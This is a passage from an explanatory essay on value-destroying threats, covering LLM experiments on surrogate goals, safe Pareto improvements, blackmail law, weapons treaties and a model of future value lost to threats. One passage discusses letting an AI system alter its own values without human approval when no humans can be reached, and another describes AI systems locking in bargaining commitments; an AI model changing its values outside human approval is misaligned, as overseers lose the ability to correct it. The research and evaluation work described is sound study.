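Fine-tuned models matched their normal responses most closely. The three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The simple prompt also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, while the other methods had almost no effect on those responses.

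To check for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. A model with a well-designed surrogate goal should behave as usual in these scenarios. It should not, for example, campaign against artists who burn banknotes.

| Method | Match to normal responses to threats | Average change when there was no threat | Effect on standard tests |
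|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Poor | Just over 5 percentage points, or more than 10 if the model could not reason first | Lower scores for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Closest | About 9 points | Little or none |
| Three steps | Nearly as close | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model | Little or none |

The researchers favour the three-step method overall, but it did not work well with every model. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable answers. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard tests, mostly because it refused more questions.

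The models are now very old. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and the strongest models they used were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Some models never gave in to threats unless they had further instructions, and some gave in to pointless threats, such as one to bake pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The researchers had to change their prompts to correct this. Newer models would probably follow the instructions better, but they might also notice sooner that burning money does not hurt anyone.

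The experiment tested only how targets respond to threats. No extorter had to choose between a real threat and a harmless one, so the results do not show that real extorters would choose the harmless one. The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real business owner might answer false rumours by advertising, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

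### Would Alice choose the harmless threat?

Alice will threaten to burn money only if she believes Bob minds it. Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* why this may be hard to establish. People usually learn what others value by watching what they do. Bob's efforts to protect animals are good evidence that he cares about them, but a well-designed surrogate goal hardly affects his behaviour, so Alice has little to observe. He could waste some resources on the surrogate goal to convince her, but that would defeat part of its purpose. Once he has the goal, he also has a reason to hide it, because extorters who know about it can use it against him.

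Baumann expects this to be easier for AI systems. Their developers could make their goals visible from the start, or an extorter could run an accurate simulation of the target. If Alice still doubts Bob, she will threaten the animals and he will respond as he would have anyway, so he is no worse off for having tried.

Even if Alice believes Bob, she may not care which threat she makes. In the example, both bring her 20 on average, so she might threaten the animals out of habit. Bob could make the harmless threat slightly more attractive by giving in to a threat to burn 9 as often as to a threat to spend 10 on mistreating animals. Alice would then expect to gain 20.4 by threatening to burn money. DiGiovanni calls such a policy concession-equivalent, because the target is as likely to give in to the harmless threat as to an equally credible harmful one that would cost the threatener slightly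 more.

Bob could instead become slightly less willing to give in to real threats. But according to Oesterheld and colleagues, if an incompetent extorter overlooked the surrogate goal, Bob would have changed his behaviour for nothing.

A small discount may not be enough if Alice knows something Bob doesn't, such as that she already has the cattle or would be embarrassed to be seen burning money. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) shows that a target in this position has to give up some bargaining power. A bigger discount makes Alice more likely to choose the harmless threat, but it also lets her demand more because the threat costs her less.

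The table applies Baumann's model to the example. It assumes that Alice's loss from each threat would vary around its average with a standard deviation of 2, that only she knows the exact losses, and that Bob is still 60 percent likely to give in.

| Average discount on the harmless threat | Chance that Alice chooses it | Average extra payment if Bob gives in | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
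| 0 | 50% | 0.6 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 76% | 1.2 | 34.3 |
| 4 | 92% | 2.1 | 28.4 |
| 6 | 98% | 3.0 | 26.5 |

A large discount is worthwhile here because the animals' suffering matters much more to Bob than the extra payment. If the threatened harm were only a little worse than giving in, he might do better without a surrogate goal.

Alice may also be less sure how much Bob minds money being burnt than how much he minds cruelty. If she dislikes that uncertainty, he has to compensate her for it. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, finds that this compensation could sometimes require a severe loss of bargaining power, particularly if the extorter would lose a lot by threatening someone who turned out not to care.

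### Bolder demands when conflict is cheap

Once Alice is threatening only to burn her own money, Bob loses nothing by refusing, so he is strongly tempted to cheat and refuse every time. If his chance of giving in fell below 20 percent, she would lose money on average by making the harmless threat, and would have a reason to go back to threatening the animals. The surrogate goal protects the animals only if Bob, or the agent bargaining for him, responds as if they were in danger.

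Simulated conflict tempts both sides to ask for more, because each has less to fear if a failed negotiation will end in a coin toss instead of a war.

DiGiovanni describes two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its rival agrees to the safe Pareto improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known from the start that its rival would not agree. An agent could meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might demand 60 percent of a resource from everyone because it expects most rivals to agree, when it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had expected them to refuse. Rivals who refuse would then face higher demands because safe Pareto improvements exist. DiGiovanni does not yet know whether agents would need to meet the second condition.

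In 2021, Vojta Kovařík raised formal objections centred on this problem, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists them among the main works on surrogate goals. Kovařík argues that the method works fully as intended only if everyone otherwise behaves as though it did not exist.

In one example, bandits demand goods from a merchant's caravan. If the demand is armed, each side ends up with 3 if the caravan gives in and loses 2 if it resists. The two sides could agree to treat unarmed demands as if they were armed. Each would then end up with 4 if the caravan gave in, because nobody would trample the goods. But the merchant, knowing about the agreement, would order the caravan to resist. The caravan would keep everything and end up with 9, while the bandits would lose 1. The bandits would still prefer unarmed demands, because they would lose 2 if the caravan resisted an armed one, so the agreement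 would leave them with a loss of 1 instead of a gain of 3.

Few people would feel sorry for the bandits, who might take up farming instead. But Kovařík points out that the same numbers could apply to rangers who keep the forest safe and charge travellers for it. If the rangers gave up, the merchant would suffer too.

Oesterheld replied that this condition was already known and that people can sometimes meet it. Suppose two parties send lawyers to negotiate and sign a contract to pay them as if the milder stakes were real. The lawyers then have a strong incentive to take those stakes seriously, even if their clients beg them not to give in. The clients might still hire more aggressive lawyers than they otherwise would. Oesterheld accepts that the problem is more serious over long periods, since someone who expects to use surrogate goals in 20 years might train their AI systems differently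 in the meantime.

Oesterheld has also identified a gap in the argument for safe Pareto improvements. The argument shows that a surrogate goal is better for Bob than his ordinary way of bargaining, but not that it is better than every alternative, such as refusing all threats. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by finding improvements that agents could add to any strategy, including the one they prefer.

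### Losing the option

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on, because of the hasty early commitments described above.

A developer might sensibly forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans. A system that locks in its demands during a commitment race could also lose the chance to adopt a surrogate goal, because such goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal will fear threats against that goal when deciding what to demand, whereas one that sets its demands first lacks this reason for restraint.

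The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda includes testing whether current models make this kind of mistake. Researchers would check whether a model recommends irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, overlooks a safe Pareto improvement that would clearly help, or is overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run such tests and what should count as an unambiguous failure.

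DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much today's models reveal about future ones. In the experience of the Center on Long-Term Risk, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. The Center is writing advice for AI companies on how to keep the option open with little effort, and building a benchmark to find out which parts of the research it can hand over to AI systems. In its summer update, it reported initial work on the tests but said a shortage of researchers was holding the programme back.

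## Could law and enforcement prevent value-destroying threats?

Bob can refuse to give in or adopt a surrogate goal, but Alice remains free to make threats and he has to deal with them himself. A shopkeeper who receives a demand for protection money can call the police. If a legal system could similarly protect people from threats against what they value morally, Bob might not need his own defences.

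### What the law forbids now

In England and Wales, a person commits blackmail under the *Theft Act 1968* by making an "unwarranted demand with menaces" to gain something or cause someone else a loss. The maximum sentence is 14 years. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes there are reasonable grounds for it and the threat is a proper way to back it up. A builder who threatens to sue over an unpaid bill meets both conditions.

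The Hobbs Act (*Interference with commerce by threats or violence* in the U.S. Code) punishes extortion that affects commerce with up to 20 years in prison. It covers obtaining another person's property, with their consent, by wrongfully using force, violence or fear. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*, the fear can be of economic harm.

Contract law deals with threats that have already worked. English courts can cancel a contract if illegitimate pressure caused someone to sign it and, when the pressure was economic, that person had no reasonable alternative. A leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel, a travel agent, sold almost nothing but tickets to and from Pakistan, and the airline was the only one operating those flights. During a dispute over unpaid commission, the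 airline cut Times Travel's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60 and gave notice that it would end their arrangement. It was entitled to do both. To stay in business, Times Travel signed a new contract that gave up its claims. It later asked the courts to cancel that contract, but the Supreme Court ruled against it.

The judges agreed that a threat to do something lawful can count as duress, but expected this to be rare in commercial bargaining. English courts have found such duress in two kinds of case. In one, someone exploits knowledge of a crime, as when a bank in the 1860s hinted that it would prosecute a man's son for forgery unless the father took on the debt. In the other, someone facing a legal claim uses underhand means to put the claimant in a weak position, then makes him drop the claim.

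The judges were cautious because people sign many contracts under some pressure. The UK Supreme Court quotes the legal scholar Peter Birks, who warned that once lawful threats can count as duress, judges must decide which pressures their society considers improper. Lord Hodge, who gave the lead judgment, answered that judges can rely on the specific situations that earlier courts identified. Neither method would help Alice and Bob much, because they do not share moral standards and no earlier case resembles theirs.

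### The paradox of blackmail

It is legal to tell a woman that her husband is having an affair, and it is legal to ask the husband for $10,000. But it is a crime to threaten to tell her unless he pays. In *Blackmail*, Berman (2011) sorts conditional threats by whether it is permissible to make them and whether it is permissible to carry them out.

| | Carrying it out is permissible | Carrying it out is impermissible |
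|---|---|---|
| Making the threat is permissible | Bargaining, such as refusing to sell below a certain price | Rare cases, perhaps including nuclear deterrence |
| Making the threat is impermissible | Blackmail, such as threatening to reveal an affair | Extortion, such as threatening to break someone's legs |

Extortion has a narrower meaning here than in discussions of bargaining. If Alice threatens to do something lawful purely for leverage, Berman would call the threat blackmail rather than extortion.

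Suppose she lives in a country where minds that run on computers have no legal protection. She threatens to create a million of them and treat them badly unless Bob pays her. Whether the law should punish her depends on what is wrong with blackmail.

Berman argues that carrying out a blackmailer's threat would also be wrong, because of the motive. Someone who reveals an affair might want to help the wife, but if they first offered to keep quiet for money, that is good evidence of a worse motive. Similarly, if Alice creates the minds after Bob refuses her demand, the demand is evidence that she did it because he refused.

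*Competing Theories of Blackmail* (Robinson, Cahill and Bartels, 2010) describes several rival theories. George Fletcher thinks blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer can keep coming back for more and so dominates the victim. Alice can also do this to her victim. James Lindgren thinks it is wrong because the blackmailer uses leverage that belongs to someone else, such as the deceived wife. His theory is harder to apply to Alice, since her leverage comes from the interests of minds that do not exist yet and would have no legal claims if they did.

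Joel Feinberg accepted the paradox and concluded that the law should punish a threat only if it should also punish the threatened act or the silence the blackmailer offers. He would therefore have legalised threats to reveal adultery. On his view, if Alice should be free to mistreat the minds, she should also be free to charge Bob for not doing it.

Many economists think blackmail should be illegal because it wastes resources. If it were legal, some people would spend money digging up secrets and others would spend money hiding them. Berman objects that this does not explain why we should punish a blackmailer who learned the secret by accident. His objection is weaker when the economic argument is applied to moral threats, because Alice has to build something to carry out her threat, and the prospect of payment gives her a reason to find out what Bob dreads most.

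A simpler answer is that the law sometimes permits harmful acts for the sake of something else. *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox* (Levy 2007) points out that disclosing a secret can be legal, even when it hurts someone, because society values free speech. Similarly, a country might let people run whatever programs they like without wanting them to take payment for not running one.

Ordinary people seem to agree most with Berman. Robinson (2013), in *Testing Competing Theories*, reports that they think blackmail wrongs the person who receives the threat, and that the wrong lies in bad faith or improper motives. But some philosophers doubt that the law should weigh motive so heavily. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, argues that in the hardest cases lawmakers are wrong to punish people for wanting to inflict a harm even when they reasonably believe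 it is the lesser evil.

### What would happen to Alice today?

If Alice bluntly demanded money, an English court might convict her of blackmail, which can include threats to do something lawful. But she would have a defence if she believed her threat was proper, and someone who regards computer minds as mere programs might honestly believe that.

She could also ask for something other than money. Another section of the *Theft Act 1968* limits "gain" and "loss" to money or other property, so the offence would not cover a demand that Bob stop campaigning for the rights of computer minds. American federal law has a similar gap. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), an investor had threatened to expose a government lawyer's alleged affair unless the lawyer recommended his fund. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this was not extortion under the Hobbs Act, because a recommendation is not property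 that one person can transfer to another.

Alice could avoid making a demand by announcing a plan to create the minds, giving a plausible business reason and waiting for Bob to make an offer. If he paid and later sued for duress, a court might find that he could have refused without losing anything of his own.

Moorhouse and MacAskill note in their Forethought essay that blackmail law typically depends on harm to the victim and sets a high threshold for it. They infer from the gaps in current law that it may be very hard to draw an objective line that excludes value-destroying threats. English law may cover more than this suggests when the threat is crude, but an extorter with a good lawyer could easily avoid it.

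They also doubt that a legal system could reliably prevent such threats while being stable and acceptable to everyone. The bargaining theory used earlier suggests one reason. Alice would lose $4,750 if a law took away her button. Bob could buy her consent, but he would have to pay her what she could have extorted. If they both have buttons, neither gains anything from them, and a ban removes the risk of mutual ruin at no loss to either. Evenly matched groups should therefore find it easiest to agree on a ban. A suffering-focused group that will not threaten suffering in return has more to gain from a ban but less to bargain with.

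An agreement may be easier to reach early. The Forethought essay observes that people do not yet know what they would value after long reflection, so they may accept rules now that they would reject once they knew. But a group that later became strong enough to profit from threats would have a reason to abandon the agreement.

### Banning the threat, the act or the means

Lawmakers could forbid Alice to threaten Bob, forbid anyone to mistreat computer minds, or keep her from getting the equipment she needs.

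| What the law targets | What officials must monitor | Who enforces it | What happens beyond any common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat | Demands, hints and the motives behind them | Police and courts, usually after the target complains | Each side judges the other's motives and decides whether to retaliate |
| The harmful act | How people treat minds or animals, even on private property | Regulators and inspectors | The act can move to places that allow it, unless outsiders can apply pressure |
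| The means | Who owns the necessary equipment and what they use it for | Licensing agencies, suppliers and inspectors | Suppliers can refuse to sell, but only until the other side can make its own |

A ban on threats interferes least with everything else people do. It may also be easier to enforce for moral threats than for ordinary blackmail, because Bob has no embarrassing secret and can report Alice freely. But courts would have to distinguish leverage from trade, which is hard in cases involving strikes, boycotts or hidden motives. They also need power over the threatener. In *R. v Pogmore*, the defence argued that English courts could not try a man for blackmail because he had sent his email from abroad. Governments have no common ruler, and they still threaten each other with force despite banning such threats in the 1945 United Nations Charter. A newer treaty bans threats to use nuclear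 weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Banning the act avoids the question of motive. If it were a crime to mistreat computer minds, Alice would be threatening to commit a crime, which is often itself a crime. The ban would also protect minds from people who were careless or cruel but made no threats, which a law against threats would not do. Few people want to mistreat minds for its own sake, so most would give up little by agreeing to a ban, although businesses that profited from mistreatment would resist.

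This works less well for harms that only some people recognise. One group may consider blasphemy the worst thing in the world while another considers it a basic freedom. A legislature that banned everything any group found abhorrent would forbid much of what other groups value most. If it banned only what nearly everyone condemned, Alice could still threaten groups with unusual values.

Denying people the means to cause harm works even against those whom punishment does not deter, such as sadists. But the computers someone could use to mistreat digital minds could also run hospitals, so officials would have to monitor how people use computers as well as who owns them.

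### What weapons bans have achieved

Chemical weapons allow a comparison between banning an act and banning the means of committing it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let governments keep them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Iraq had joined the protocol, but in the 1980s it used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and its own Kurdish population.

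The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, also forbids governments to make or own the weapons. Its 193 member states must declare their stocks, destroy them and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared about 72,000 tonnes in total, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cheated anyway. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. A treaty can't ban chlorine outright, because people need it to purify water.

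The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans possession too but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Outsiders suspected this after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but Russia did not admit the cause until 1992.

These treaties suggest that a ban on the means can remove most of an arsenal if inspectors can check it, and that a ban without inspection may only lead states to hide their programmes. They probably make bans on moral threats look easier than they would be. Chemical weapons are not very useful against well-equipped troops, and the strongest states had other ways to deter each other, so those states gave up little. An extorter who could do a hundred units of harm for every unit of resources used would give up far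 more. Computer minds would also be easier to hide than tonnes of nerve agent.

Inspection becomes harder still if the parties live in different solar systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly imagine groups bargaining before people settle space widely, when the groups could still set up a common authority. According to the Forethought essay, superintelligence will probably allow unbreakable contracts. These might partly replace a common authority, since each group could bind itself never to threaten the others, but they would not restrain a group that refused to sign.

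### The danger from the enforcer

Anyone strong enough to stop every threat is also strong enough to make threats that nobody can resist. Lawmakers already recognise a small version of this problem. The Hobbs Act covers property that officials obtain "under color of official right", and the Justice Department explains that prosecutors need not show that the official induced the payment. The Congressional Research Service's *Robbery, Extortion, and Bribery in One Place* notes that prosecutors often use the law against corrupt officials. They can do so because the state is stronger than the official, but nobody could prosecute an enforcer with no rival.

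Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deal is worth 60 to Bob's group and that threats reduce this by 10 on average. An enforcer would end the threats but might turn on the group and leave it with nothing. Bob should accept the enforcer if the chance of this is below one in six. If a corrupt enforcer could also create things that Bob considers terrible, leaving his group at −100, the chance would have to be below one in 16. Suffering-focused groups may therefore have the most to gain or lose, depending on whether the enforcer is honest. Screening the people in charge for malevolence would reduce the risk, but an enforcer can do harm without being malevolent.

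A majority could use the same powers to ban things it has little use for but a minority values above everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to laws against MDMA and psychedelics, which they think are arguably not very harmful to society and which a minority values highly. If the minority's ideal future depended on something the majority found distasteful, a ban could harm the minority more than extortion would. A ban is also harder to resist than a threat, because the majority isn't using it to extract a concession.

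Banning only a short list of acts that almost nobody wants for their own sake would reduce this danger. It would leave some threats legal, but it would give officials less reason to watch everything people do and fewer excuses to ban what they dislike.

Another safeguard is to separate inspection from punishment, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Its inspection body, the OPCW, has no troops and relies on governments to act on its findings, so it could hardly extort anyone. For the same reason, it could not punish Syria on its own. When a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for a 2017 sarin attack, Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end the investigation.

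## How much of the future's value could threats and conflict destroy?

Even under good laws, honest enforcers would probably miss some threats, and some of the people making those threats would carry them out. The value lost depends on what share of all resources is used to carry out threats and how much harm those resources do.

### A simple model

Suppose people put a share t of all resources into the worst threats they can carry out, and put everything else to its best possible use. If the best possible future scores 1 and an empty one scores 0, the future is worth

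(1 − t) − kt

where k is the badness ratio. Moorhouse and MacAskill give two examples in a footnote. If t is 1 percent and k is 1, the other 99 percent of resources produce 0.99 and the threats subtract 0.01, which leaves 0.98. The future loses two percentage points, one because of the harm and one because those resources could have done good instead. If k is 100, the threats subtract a full 1, and the total is −0.01, slightly worse than an empty universe.

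The total is zero when k equals (1 − t)/t. The table gives this break-even k for several values of t, and the future's value as a percentage of the best possible value.

| Share of resources in executed threats (t) | Break-even k | Value if k is 1 | Value if k is 10 | Value if k is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99.98% | 99.89% | 98.99% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.8% | 98.9% | 89.9% |
| 1% | 99 | 98% | 89% | −1% |
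| 5% | 19 | 90% | 45% | −405% |
| 10% | 9 | 80% | −10% | −910% |
| 50% | 1 | 0% | −450% | −4,950% |

If k is between 4 and 10, as MacAskill's weights for suffering would suggest, executed threats would have to use 9 to 20 percent of all resources to cancel everything good. A share of 0.01 percent is enough if k is 10,000.

### Milder threats and less perfect futures

The model assumes that people certainly carry out the threats and that the harm is as bad as it could be. Let e be the chance that they carry them out, and f the harm they do as a fraction of the worst case. If the resources would otherwise go to their best use, the future is worth on average

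1 − e × t × (1 + f × k)

With t at 1 percent and k at 100, threats a tenth as bad as the worst case would leave 0.89 if people were sure to carry them out, and 0.978 if there was only a 20 percent chance. If k is very high, even mild threats can make the average value negative. With k at 10,000 and the same 20 percent chance, this happens once the threats do more than about 5 percent of the worst-case harm.

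The model also assumes that all other resources go to their best use, which may understate the importance of threats. According to the Forethought essay, MacAskill expects the future to achieve only 5 to 10 percent of its potential value if humanity survives. That estimate presumably already allows for some harm from threats, so it is only a rough guide here. If resources outside threats do a tenth of the good they could, every break-even k in the table falls to a tenth of its value, from 99 to 9.9 when t is 1 percent. Worst-case threats would then cancel the good if they used just 2.4 percent of all resources when k is 4, or 1 percent when k is 10.

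This result depends on threateners being better at causing harm than other people are at doing good. If threateners also achieved only a tenth of what was possible, the break-even k would go back up to 99. An extorter who studies what the target dreads may well do better than a tenth, but nobody knows by how much.

The formula also leaves out the resources that people hand over to extorters or spend on protection. Each percentage point of resources lost this way reduces value by one point, whatever k is. If extorters took 30 percent of the world's resources and did nothing worthwhile with them, the loss would be as large as if 1 percent went to executed threats and k was 29. Classical utilitarians who think k is 1 may therefore have more to fear from extorters' takings and spending on protection than from executed threats.

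### How the answer depends on the moral view

The formula works only for linear values. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a wider range of views and ask whether trade between groups would produce a mostly-great future, one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. They assume executed threats take a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Limits on value | How the view adds goods and bads | Do bads weigh much more? | Prospects if some people carry out threats |
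|---|---|---|---|
| A cap on goodness | Together | No | A mostly-great future is likely |
| A cap on goodness | Together | Yes | A mostly-great future is unlikely |
| A cap on goodness and a floor at least as far from zero | Separately | No, or somewhat | The future is worth zero at most |
| A cap on goodness, with no floor or a very low one | Separately | Yes | The future is probably worse than nothing |
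| No cap | Makes no difference | No | Uncertain |
| No cap | Makes no difference | Yes | A mostly-great future is unlikely |

The first two rows are joint views, which apply the cap to goods minus bads. Suppose that on one such view, the good that 1 percent of resources can do is enough to reach the cap, and that another 1 percent goes to executed threats. If k is 1, the rest of the resources produce far more good than the cap requires, so the threats don't reduce the future's value. This holds until k reaches 98, where goods minus bads are just enough to reach the cap. At 99 the goods and bads cancel out, and above that the future is worse than an empty one on this view. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt views of this kind partly because they find it strange that such a small change could turn a near-perfect future into a worthless one.

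Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the separate views in the third and fourth rows, where surplus good does not offset bads, with a civilisation that has settled all 10²² stars within reach. If one ideal solar system would bring value on such a view at least halfway to its cap, and one terrible solar system would bring it at least halfway to an equally distant floor, then bads amounting to a single solar system, or one part in 10²², would rule out a mostly-great future. The same fraction of the world's present wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, is four millionths of a cent.

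A civilisation that put 1 percent of its resources into threats would reach both the cap and any floor. If the two are equally far from zero, they cancel out. If the floor is much lower or does not exist, the bads outweigh the goods. Threats are not the only danger on these views, because ordinary cruelty or carelessness could easily use up more than one part in 10²² of its resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if a society could prevent value-destroying threats, linear views would be the only ones on which trade failed to produce a mostly-great future. For that to hold in the third and fourth rows, trade would also have to eliminate almost every other bad.

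The last two rows are the linear views, to which the formula applies directly. If bads do not weigh more than goods, devoting 1 percent of resources to threats lowers the future's value by only two points. In that case, the outcome is uncertain mainly because groups with linear values have little to offer each other. If bads weigh more, a k of 49 is enough for the same threats to halve the value of an otherwise perfect future. Halving it would take 10 percent of resources if k is 4, and 4.5 percent if k is 10.

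Some people who think their values are bounded belong in these rows. If someone thinks the total value of the universe has an upper limit, and the universe is vastly larger than the part humanity can reach, nothing we do will bring the total noticeably closer to that limit, so each extra galaxy adds about as much value as the last.

Someone who is unsure which view is right also has to decide how to combine them. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person gives equal credence to three views, all of which score extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Two of them score the worst feasible future at −1. The third, which limits how good a future can be but not how bad, scores it at −10,000. The worst future's average score is therefore −3,334, so a 1 in 3,335 chance of it, with the best future otherwise certain, would be no better than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill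 think this is an implausible way to combine views, because each view's influence depends on how large the reachable universe happens to be. They prefer a method that scales the views so that none has higher stakes in general than the others.

### What share of resources might go to threats?

Moorhouse and MacAskill do not estimate t, and their 1 percent is only an illustration. Nobody else seems to have published an estimate. The nearest evidence is about how much people spend on rivalry and war.

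In the economist Gordon Tullock's simple model of rivalry, each side's chance of winning a prize equals its share of total spending. If two equal rivals compete for $100, each spends $25. Another dollar would then raise either rival's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about a dollar, so neither has a reason to spend more or less. Together they spend half of the prize. With n equal rivals, the fraction spent is (n − 1)/n, which is 80 percent for five rivals and 99 percent for a hundred.

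Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, note that real rivals, such as lobbyists, often spend very little compared with what is at stake, while volunteers in experiments sometimes spend more than the prize is worth. They suggest that both could happen if each extra dollar of winnings matters less than the last. Rivals would then spend a much larger fraction of the prize's value when the prize is small. In one version of their model, rivals divide the prize in proportion to their spending and value their winnings at the square root of the amount. Making the prize 100 times larger then cuts the fraction they spend to a tenth of what it was.

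If this is right, groups with bounded values might waste only a tiny fraction of a galaxy fighting over it, but two groups with linear values would still spend half of whatever they were fighting over. On a linear view, wasting half of all resources would cost 50 points. For anyone with a k below 49, that is more than they would lose from 1 percent in worst-case threats.

But Tullock's model is a poor guide to t. Its rivals cannot make a deal. Peace is never stable, because if neither rival spent anything, either could take the whole prize by spending a cent. The money they spend is also wasted, not used to do what the other side dreads. We can therefore learn more from the model about how much a failure to cooperate might waste than about how much harm threats would do.

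Military budgets at least measure actual spending. World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5 percent of world output, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. China spent an estimated 1.7 percent of its output, the United States 3.1 percent and Russia 7.5 percent. Ukraine, which was fighting for its survival, spent 40 percent, up from 3.7 percent in 2016.

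Most military spending pays for soldiers and weapons meant to prevent or repel an attack, so it belongs with the costs of protection and reduces value by about 2.5 points whatever k is. It would be a serious mistake to use 2.5 percent as t, which would give a break-even k of 39, or Ukraine's 40 percent, which would give only 1.5. Military budgets also leave out the damage that weapons do. They may be most useful for showing how fast spending can rise when a conflict breaks out, which an average over peaceful years would miss.

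Past wars give some idea of the damage. The Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people, or about 3 percent of everyone alive at the time. It is unclear how many of these deaths should count as executed threats. Some bombing was meant to force a surrender, but much of the killing, including the Holocaust, had nothing to do with leverage. Armies also mostly tried to win, rather than to use their resources in the way their enemies would find most horrifying. A few huge wars account for so much of the total death toll that an average over past centuries is a poor guide to the next war, and the record could not include a war that killed everyone.

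### Building an estimate from its parts

We could instead break t into parts that people can debate separately. Suppose that groups willing to make threats own 10 percent of all resources, stake a tenth of those resources on threats, and carry out a quarter of their threats. Then t is 0.25 percent, and the break-even k is 399. If such groups owned half of all resources, staked a fifth of them on threats, and carried out 40 percent of their threats, t would be 4 percent and the break-even k only 24. All these numbers are invented, but none is obviously absurd.

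However, the stake and k are probably not independent. For the target that owns 30 percent of the world's resources and has a k of 100, a threatener who stakes slightly more than 0.3 percent of the world's resources can already threaten a harm worse than losing everything the target owns. A larger stake could not extract more. If extorters stopped there, carrying out the threat would do about 30 points of harm, compared with about 100 if they staked the full 1 percent. A higher k would then lead to smaller stakes, and the harm would depend mainly on how much the target had to lose.

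Extorters might not stop there, because threatening greater harm lowers the target's critical risk. Several extorters could also each threaten enough harm to take everything, and a sadist would have no reason to limit the harm to what the target can give up.

### What people have estimated

Several people have published estimates of related risks, but none isolates the loss from threats. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimated a chance of about 70 percent that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduced. Tomasik reached this personal judgement by comparing ways settling space could reduce suffering with ways it could add to it. For example, people might rescue suffering animals on other planets, but nobody has found any, and people might spread animals from Earth instead.

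The 70 percent covers suffering from any cause, and it doesn't account for happiness or for possible compromises between people with different values. Someone could therefore accept it and still believe that the future will be very good overall, since a civilisation spread over billions of stars could contain more suffering than Earth does today and far more happiness.

MacAskill's estimate that the future will achieve 5 to 10 percent of its potential counts both happiness and suffering. According to the Forethought essay, he put the figure below 1 percent in an earlier book, raised it to nearly 10 percent after encountering some of the essay's arguments about convergence and trade, and then lowered it slightly after analysing them further. An essay from the Sentience Institute combines several sets of numerical estimates, adjusts for other people's opinions and concludes that the expected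 value of human expansion is "not highly positive". Threats are at most one of several factors in these judgements.

Forecasts of war are more specific. In *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, forecasters working with Sentinel, a group that tries to spot and limit emerging catastrophes, put the probability of a calamity caused by war at 23 percent, with estimates ranging from 18 to 40 percent. They put the probability for a natural pandemic at 22 percent. The nuclear forecasts by Williams, Karger and colleagues are much lower and cover a narrower, deadlier event. Humanity could recover from either kind of disaster, so converting any of these probabilities into a value for t requires an estimate of the lasting damage.

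### Negligible or decisive?

One argument that the losses will be negligible is that capable agents have reasons to avoid carrying out threats. If t is 0.25 percent and k is 10, the loss is less than three points. MacAskill's estimate implies that humanity will miss at least 90 points for all reasons combined, so even halving the loss from threats would achieve little compared with improving the future by a few points in other ways. MacAskill expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods. He suspects, though he is far from certain, that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than reducing s-risks (risks of astronomical amounts of suffering). He adds that s-risks are so hard to reduce that many people who focus on them have concluded they are "clueless".

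An astronomical amount of suffering could also be a tiny part of an even larger future. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* would count a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings as an s-risk even if it also contained 10³⁵ happy ones, or ten billion for each unhappy one. Even if someone gave each unhappy being 1,000 times the weight of a happy one, the suffering would cancel only a ten-millionth of the happiness.

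People who think the losses could be decisive point out that, in the same example, there would be more than a quadrillion times as many unhappy beings as there are people alive today, and the happiness of others would do nothing for them. Anyone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering will also be unmoved by the 90 missing points, because failing to create happy beings harms nobody. If k were 10,000, the same 0.25 percent of resources would leave the future at about −24, or 24 times as bad as the best future is good.

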